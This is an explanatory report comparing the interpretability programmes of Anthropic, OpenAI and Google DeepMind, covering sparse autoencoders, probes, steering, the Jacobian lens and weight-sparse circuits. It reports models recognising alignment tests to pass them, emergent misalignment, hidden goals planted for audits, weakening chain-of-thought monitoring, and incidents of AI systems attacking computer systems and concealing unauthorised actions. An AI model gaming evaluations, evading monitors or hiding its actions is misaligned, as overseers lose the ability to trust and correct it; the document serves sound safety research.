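# Does interpretability investment set Anthropic apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

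## What did Anthropic claim about interpretability, and what would make it a real difference?

Interpretability researchers explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, including the numbers it computes before producing an output. Most other testing covers only what a model writes or does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has treated interpretability as central since its founding. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged two rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to put more into it. All three companies employ interpretability researchers. The question is whether Anthropic's commitment differs from theirs in substance, or mainly in how much the company talks about it.

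### Why a model's builders do not know how it works

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for that feature, but nobody writes a language model's abilities this way. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose an architecture (layers of simple arithmetic units, or neurons) and a body of training text. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts the text well. Nothing in that procedure pushes the weights to make sense to a person, and mostly they don't. A developer can print out every weight and still not know why the model chose one word over another.

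When a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. These change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed. Early researchers tried to interpret activations one neuron at a time. This partly worked in image models, where they found neurons that respond to wheels, and a neuron that responds to cars partly because the wheel neurons in the layer below are active. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns across many neurons. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise.

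Nick Cammarata disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. He argues that the field misread its best-known evidence, including his own work with Olah. One famous neuron in an image model fired for both cats and cars, which looked like two unrelated concepts sharing a neuron; he now thinks it responds to a V shape that both have. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he counts only 2 to 4% of what he examined as not yet understood. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly and skip some of the methods described below.

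### Reading activations with a dictionary or with a probe

The tool that researchers built to untangle superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network, which they train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

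$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $\mathbf{f}$ is usually far longer than $\mathbf{x}$, and most of its entries should be zero for any given input. Training minimises a loss with two parts, which *SAE-RNA* (2025), an application of the method to models of RNA, writes out in full:

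$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the active features. A larger $\lambda$ forces the SAE to use fewer features. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers collect inputs that they have already labelled as having some property or lacking it, and fit a classifier to the activations:

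$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present.

A toy case shows how the two differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model represents three concepts in it: French text as the direction (1, 0), computer code as (0, 1), and hedging as (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose also that the SAE uses exactly these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with zero biases and $\lambda = 0.1$. A sentence full of hedging produces the activations (−3, −4). The encoder gives 0 for French, 0 for code and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for hedging. The decoder multiplies the hedging direction by 5 and recovers (−3, −4) exactly, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.5. A probe for hedging with $\mathbf{w}$ = (0, −1) and $b$ = −2 returns σ(4 − 2), or 0.88, for this sentence and 0.12 for a plain French sentence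 with activations (5, 0).

Now suppose a sentence is both French and hedging, each at strength 5. The activations add up to (2, −4). The SAE gives 2 for French and 2 for hedging, and its reconstruction (0.8, −1.6) has a squared error of 7.2. The probe still returns 0.88. So the SAE detected both concepts without labels but underestimated their strength. The probe was accurate about hedging but gave no information about French or any other unlabelled concept.

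The trade-off matters for safety work because a probe for deception needs examples of deception to learn from, and a developer may not have realistic ones. An SAE might reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for, and *Position* (2025) recommends using SAEs for this. But an SAE doesn't label its features, so a person or another AI model has to work out what each one represents from the inputs that activate it. The features it finds also may not include the one that matters. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

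Researchers can also intervene by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. In the toy case, adding a multiple of (−0.6, −0.8) should produce more hedging. Anthropic's best-known demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

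A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* that tracing such steps took a human expert several hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method also only approximated the model and did not capture how the model shifts weight between parts of the prompt.

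### A shared origin

Anthropic's interpretability research grew out of earlier work at Google and OpenAI. Olah was among the first to attempt a systematic programme of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. He pursued it at Google and then at OpenAI, before leaving to found Anthropic with Amodei, who had also worked at both companies, and others. There they shifted the work from image models to language models. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* lists mechanistic interpretability among the research directions the company is most excited about.

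Methods moved between labs about as freely as people did. Amodei credits the discovery that SAEs work on language models to Anthropic "in parallel with others", and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) demonstrated the technique on Pythia-70M, a small open model. Anthropic uses AI systems to label features automatically, and in 2023 OpenAI published a project that Cammarata had started there, which used language models to explain neurons. A claim that Anthropic stands apart therefore has to rest on what it did with these shared methods, rather than on having invented the field.

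### Amodei's essay of April 2025

*Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) covered the essay on 25 April 2025, the day after Amodei published it. Amodei argues that the opacity of models makes it hard to check for a danger that worries developers, which is that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. They can test for this by talking to the model, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Behavioural tests therefore have trouble ruling deception out, and they also have trouble establishing it, since nobody can observe a model thinking deceitful thoughts. He suggests this is why some people find the theoretical case for the danger compelling and others find it laughable, and he has some sympathy for both reactions.

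His remedy is a "brain scan" of the finished model, which would have a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). Developers would scan the model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI before and after treatment. If developers trained a model directly on the scan results, however, they might teach it to look healthy, and the scan would no longer be an independent check. He therefore wants companies to treat the scan like a hidden exam and use it sparingly.

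Amodei cited one experiment as evidence that the idea could work. A team at Anthropic deliberately planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find and could also use other methods. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* objects to treating interpretability as the only way to detect deception. It recommends using interpretability to supplement other techniques, such as staging situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. Amodei says in a footnote that interpretability is not Anthropic's only tool, so the disagreement is over how much to rely on it.

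Amodei thought that AI might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable "MRI for AI", but within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. By his own estimates, that would be too late. He therefore asked for more researchers, for laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and for controls on chip exports to China that might gain a year or two. He was sceptical at the time that companies could slow down voluntarily, but by September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

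Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not say what counts as a problem, how many make "most", or who would judge reliability. He also did not explain how this target fits with an MRI that might be a decade off. Presumably the 2027 target was a rougher tool, one that would miss some faults and might not work on the most advanced models.

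It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will meet that goal, but its later commitments have been more modest. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) lists an aim for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to the company's alignment assessments by 1 October 2026. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of achieving it. On 19 October the company retired the wider goal that included this aim, while stating that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. Anthropic's current roadmap (2026) sets no dated target for interpretability. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift from full reverse engineering towards nearer-term safety work.

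### Strategy or branding

Amodei wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts" and encouraged them to put more resources into the field. He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in the market, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision, and that competitors who disliked that prospect should invest too. He also said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups (it holds a stake in Goodfire, where Cammarata now works) and that its interpretability team was hiring.

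This makes it hard to infer motives from the essay. A company might publish such a piece because it sincerely believed in the race, or because it wanted customers and recruits to associate it with safety. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) called a later Amodei essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, though he did not think Amodei insincere. He noted that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large business customers, because the same measures made its models more reliable. Amodei's advice to OpenAI and DeepMind is slight evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic's advantage would have shrunk if they had taken it. But Anthropic risked little by giving the advice if they were unlikely to follow it. Conduct is better evidence than motive, and there are three tests of it.

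Anthropic's research aims are distinctive if its researchers are trying to learn something that their counterparts elsewhere are not. Trying to reverse-engineer whole models is a different kind of aim from trying to detect a particular fault with as few resources as possible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction between reverse engineering and probing for concepts chosen in advance. If their aims have converged, the companies could still differ in how hard they pursue them.

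The resources test measures this in staff, money and computing power. Google is many times larger than Anthropic, so absolute numbers can mislead. The share of a company's research effort that goes to interpretability also matters, as does whether the work continues when people leave.

The most demanding test is use, meaning whether interpretability changes how a company examines a model before release and what it then decides. Anthropic says all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. That is a start, but it would count for much more if a finding had led Anthropic to delay a model or return it to training when behavioural tests alone would have cleared it for release.

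Publication counts are a poor substitute for any of these. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 35 posts under interpretability and 50 under alignment. This might mean that interpretability is the smaller effort, or only that its researchers write longer papers. The items also vary widely in weight. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), for example, describe an improved technique for reading a model's intermediate layers in *Circuits Updates*, a series that Anthropic asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Many papers can't be credited to a single company. Sharkey and colleagues include three researchers from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind, alongside others from universities and nonprofits. A company may also keep its most useful internal tools to itself. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding that, in model cards and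 risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Publicity is even weaker evidence of a real difference. According to Gülen's headline, Anthropic wanted to "decode AI" by 2027, but its stated goal was the much smaller one of detecting most problems. When Cammarata's essay appeared, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

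## Do Anthropic and Google DeepMind still pursue different research aims?

In 2024 the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were doing similar work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic had scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet. At DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues published improved SAE designs and gave outside researchers early access to SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. The full release, Gemma Scope, had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Few university groups could afford to train that many, so DeepMind released them for free to let those groups study a capable model. The DeepMind team hoped that SAEs would lead to a readable description of any activation, which would have made most other problems in interpretability easier.

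### DeepMind's test of its own method

Researchers can't check an SAE against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. DeepMind's team had mostly judged its SAEs by how closely they reconstructed activations while using few features, but a good score did not mean an SAE was useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on a different kind of test. They reasoned that SAEs should already beat simpler methods at some practical task if they were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model.

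They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the detector's training data because they expected SAEs to have an advantage on that task. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to do so.

The team trained its probes for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some alarming prompts innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises not used in training.

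The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

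The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. Its performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If the 0.048 is also a drop in AUROC, this probe ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the probe on the original activations. The SAE's reconstruction had evidently lost some of the information that mattered.

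SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks separated the two training sets very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers cleaned the data, which improved the linear probe too. They thought they could have found the problem by other means, given time.

DeepMind's team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research, and speculated that the whole field had over-invested in it. This experiment alone would not have justified that decision, but other groups had also reported poor results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the successes were mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting biology-related misuse, but DeepMind's team could not get a comparable benefit on its own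 task.

### Was it a fair test?

In the discussion that followed, Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks objected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that handle unfamiliar prompts better. In his view, the team had tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis about classifiers that could be false however good the SAE is. He thought the result counted against interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

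One of the DeepMind authors replied that the decision rested on many pieces of evidence, and that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. He argued that if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. He would have been content with an SAE probe that performed nearly as well as a linear probe. To him, a wide gap suggested that either the SAEs had missed the right concepts or harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model.

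Marks is right about the probes that used a few features, but his objection doesn't cover the probe on the full reconstruction, which could use everything the SAE had kept and still did worse. So the experiment is some evidence against the SAEs themselves, at least the ones DeepMind had in early 2025.

The exchange also shows how little the argument followed company lines, since Marks, an Anthropic researcher, defended SAEs on practical grounds about eight months before DeepMind's team published its own case for practicality. Marks said he had never needed SAEs to be complete or exact. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He attributed about 35% of the field's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the value lay in overseeing a model's thinking where developers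 cannot collect data that isolates the thinking they are worried about.

### The pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads that team, and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks because their own and others' progress had disappointed them, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. The models had also become more interesting to study, since they now showed hints of scheming and of noticing when someone was testing them.

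The new approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability, starts from a "North Star", a real goal for making advanced AI safe. Researchers usually can't work on that goal directly, because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they pick a proxy task they can measure today. Success on the task should change their minds about whether they are getting closer to the goal. One proxy task is to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Another is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Under this approach, researchers should try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and develop new ones only when those fail.

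Nanda and his colleagues took their leading example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team derived a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. Nanda and his colleagues concluded that interpretability researchers were the right people for this work, even though it involved very little understanding of the model.

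A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but fail against a strategic liar, so the DeepMind team wants researchers to keep looking for ways in which success on the proxy might not mean progress towards the goal. The team also wants work to produce results within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter warned that considering only plans expected to work within ten years breeds a sense of scarcity. The worry has some force, because a method that needs a decade of groundwork would score badly on every proxy task until the end. The team concedes that it can't rule out success for the ambitious programme, which it calls one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

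### Nanda against the brain scan

This position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope for a "brain scan" of finished models. Amodei wrote about succeeding at interpretability before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". Nanda had argued earlier in 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that nobody should count on that success.

Showing that a model is not deceptive is harder than showing that it is, because researchers must be confident that no deceptive plan exists anywhere in it, while finding one is enough to condemn it. Any part of the computation they can't read could contain deception. DeepMind's team saw no sign that the errors in sparse autoencoder reconstructions would go away. Experiments that disable one part of a network can also mislead, because other parts sometimes compensate.

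Nanda instead proposes using partial readings alongside other checks. As Wiblin summarised his view after interviewing him in July 2025, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through". Taken literally, that would catch about 81% of the concepts in use. Such a tool would be very useful to an investigator looking for leads, but a company could not rely on it alone to certify a model as honest, especially if the model had learned to do its most harmful reasoning with concepts the tool misses.

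Amodei didn't expect a reliable scan until the 2030s, and the shortcomings of present tools don't rule out better ones. But for the next few years, Nanda's view looks closer to the truth. Anthropic's own 2026 target, for interpretability to add a useful signal to behavioural tests, is consistent with his view.

### DeepMind stayed in the field

DeepMind deprioritised SAE research but did not abandon SAEs. In the same month as the pragmatic statement, it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release includes SAEs and transcoders, related tools that help researchers trace how one set of features produces another. DeepMind's team still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things that researchers had not thought to look for, but objected to using them where someone already knows what to look for and can build a dataset.

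Nanda was also still doing technical work on models' internals in 2026, including a close examination of Anthropic's newest method, the Jacobian lens.

### Anthropic's update of December 2026

About a year after DeepMind's statement, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

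Lindsey's first reason is what the company's safety work needs now. Developers rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model by reading its written reasoning. This is becoming less dependable as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings strengthen the case for white-box monitoring, which checks the model's activations instead.

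The other pressure comes from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation led to its decision. Lindsey's team has put a lot of effort into such investigations. It also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, so developers can prevent some of these failures.

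The team still does some basic science on how models think and how what they learn in training generalizes to new situations. The Jacobian lens is a good example of how such work can quickly produce useful results.

### The Jacobian lens

According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude, starting with concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it did.

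A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At its last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ converts the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the activations of an earlier layer. The results there are often gibberish, because earlier layers may represent the same concept in different coordinates. The Jacobian lens first translates between the two. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one position in the text would alter the final activations at that position $t$ and at every later one $t'$. They average this over a thousand prompts:

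$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one sentence.

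Suppose a model has only two words and two numbers per layer. At the last layer, a high first number produces "fake" and a high second number produces "Paris". The layers between an earlier layer and the last one swap the two numbers. If the earlier layer's activations are (0.5, 3), the logit lens wrongly ranks "Paris" first. The Jacobian lens applies the swap and gets (3, 0.5). Leaving out the rescaling, this gives "fake" a share of 92%.

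The real lens produces a short list of words for each point in the text. When Claude read fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "injection", though it did not necessarily mention either word in its answer. Gurnee and colleagues also found "secretly" and "trick" in the lists for a model trained to write malicious code.

These representations affect what the model does. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked about the language, Claude answered French, and it named the franc as the old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish. The lens seems to reach the part of the model that handles deliberate reasoning but not its automatic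 fluency. Anthropic reports that Claude could still converse normally without these representations but lost its more advanced reasoning.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

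Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the original paper. In his published commentary, he reports that he and two junior researchers he mentors reproduced its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. The multilingual results held up, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, which he thought might be because his team made mistakes or used a weaker model. He also doubted one of the safety results, in which a model behaved worse after Anthropic's researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. They may only have stopped it from writing words such as "eval", which would itself change its later reasoning.

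Nanda still considered the paper fantastic. He expects the lens to produce false alarms and to miss things, so he would use it to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, not to confirm them. The lens takes fewer resources to build than an SAE, and he wants to reproduce it for audits of Gemini, Google's main model. Anthropic's basic science had met the standard of practical usefulness that DeepMind's team sets for its own work.

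### How much difference remains

The two teams' aims have largely converged. Both now choose most of their work for its likely use in safety, and both accept a partial understanding of models. DeepMind made the change first and explained it more fully. Anthropic began changing its work before it announced the change, as the steering work on Sonnet 4.5 shows, and Lindsey describes a shift over the past year.

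Anthropic and DeepMind have also moved closer in their standards of evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether single neurons could detect harmful text. It compared the neurons with simpler and more conventional methods, much as DeepMind had done with SAEs. The neurons beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

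Anthropic and Google DeepMind still differ mostly in how long they are willing to pursue a difficult aim. Some of Anthropic's researchers still want to read a neural network as one reads a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one obstacle to this, which is that superposition makes a model's weights appear to connect unrelated features. The researchers want to identify and remove these spurious connections so that they can see the real ones. They worked on a one-layer model, which is far simpler than Claude. Anthropic's fellows were also still developing new kinds of SAE in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

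DeepMind's team would allow such projects as curiosity-driven research, but it aims to limit the exploratory phase to about two weeks and then look for a task that would validate the result. It regards basic science without clear milestones as "fumbling in the dark". Anthropic appears willing to wait longer. This difference could matter a great deal if full reverse engineering turns out to be possible, since Anthropic would have kept working on it while DeepMind's team had mostly moved on. For now, the difference affects a shrinking part of Anthropic's programme, and DeepMind can use whatever Anthropic publishes.

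## How much do the companies invest, and what did OpenAI lose when researchers left?

Outsiders can see the three companies' papers, job moves and a few deals, but very little about what they spend on interpretability.

### What the public figures cover

Anthropic's interpretability page describes the team's aims and lists its publications, but does not give its headcount, budget or computing power. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote on its job page for an interpretability research manager that it was "actively growing" its team of interpretability engineers and scientists, though it had no manager positions open. The job page did not give the team's size.

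Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a planned sale of shares to the public, says that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. That duty sets no minimum for any line of research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay for almost any interpretability programme it wanted, but these totals don't show how much it spends on interpretability. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic downplays in the filing its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

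The best indication of Google DeepMind's investment is the engineering behind its free releases. DeepMind reported in 2024 that the first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and that it stored about 20 petabytes of activations. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, gives about 110 petabytes and more than a trillion trained parameters for Gemma Scope 2. If that is right, DeepMind stored about five times as much data for the second release, a large effort given that the team had downgraded the method. These figures cover only those two projects and exclude any work the team does on Gemini.

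Author lists are a poor substitute for headcounts. Eight people signed DeepMind's pragmatic statement, and six wrote OpenAI's most ambitious interpretability paper of 2025. Eighteen wrote a single post by the startup Goodfire, but that doesn't show that Goodfire outspends Google. Some lists include students and visitors, while staff who build internal tools may never appear on one. The same person can also be counted at two companies within a year.

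Anthropic probably devotes a larger share of its research to interpretability than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but this is an inference from its size and stated priorities, and no published figure confirms it.

### OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and on "personas"

OpenAI had a serious interpretability programme too. In June 2024, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Leo Gao, Jeff Wu and others at OpenAI, described a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations. The SAE found many recognisable concepts, but its reconstruction of the activations lost a good deal of the information GPT-4 used. When the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with that reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

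A year later OpenAI put SAEs to a more practical use, studying emergent misalignment, which other researchers had discovered. This happens when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training. The feature that stood out was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment. The team had applied interpretability to a concrete safety problem months before DeepMind argued that the field should do so.

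### Training a model to be easier to read

OpenAI's next major project was much more ambitious. Most interpretability researchers try to untangle a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained new models to be less tangled from the start.

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network, so training favors keeping each concept in one place. The models resembled GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and were trained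 on Python code.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every node $i$ (a neuron, or a place where the model reads or writes information) a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0:

$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

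A node keeps its normal activation $x_i$ if its switch is 1 and is fixed at its average activation $\bar{x}_i$ if its switch is 0, so a node that is switched off carries no information about the current input. An automatic search switched off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which by the usual measure of loss means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

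The team ran the same search on dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense models. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test, disabling only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks.

### How the quotation-mark circuit works

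The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another neuron outputs a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.

The second step happens in an attention head in layer 10. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens. The head multiplies a "query" number at the current token by a "key" number at each earlier token, and copies "values" mainly from the tokens where the product is large. Here the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds of quotation mark.

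Suppose three tokens precede the point where the quotation should end, and only the first contains a quotation mark. With a query of 5 and keys of 1, 0 and 0, the products are 5, 0 and 0. The softmax function turns these into attention weights of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. If the value is +1 for a double mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs about +0.99, and the model writes a double mark. For a single mark the value is −1, the output is −0.99, and the model writes a single one. (The numbers are invented, but the steps are those of the real circuit.)

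The researchers tested their understanding on a second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake from a diagram of the circuit is much stronger evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description of it.

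### Too expensive for frontier models

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A more basic limitation is that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues thought such models were unlikely ever to match frontier models. The researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier models have many thousands of times more.

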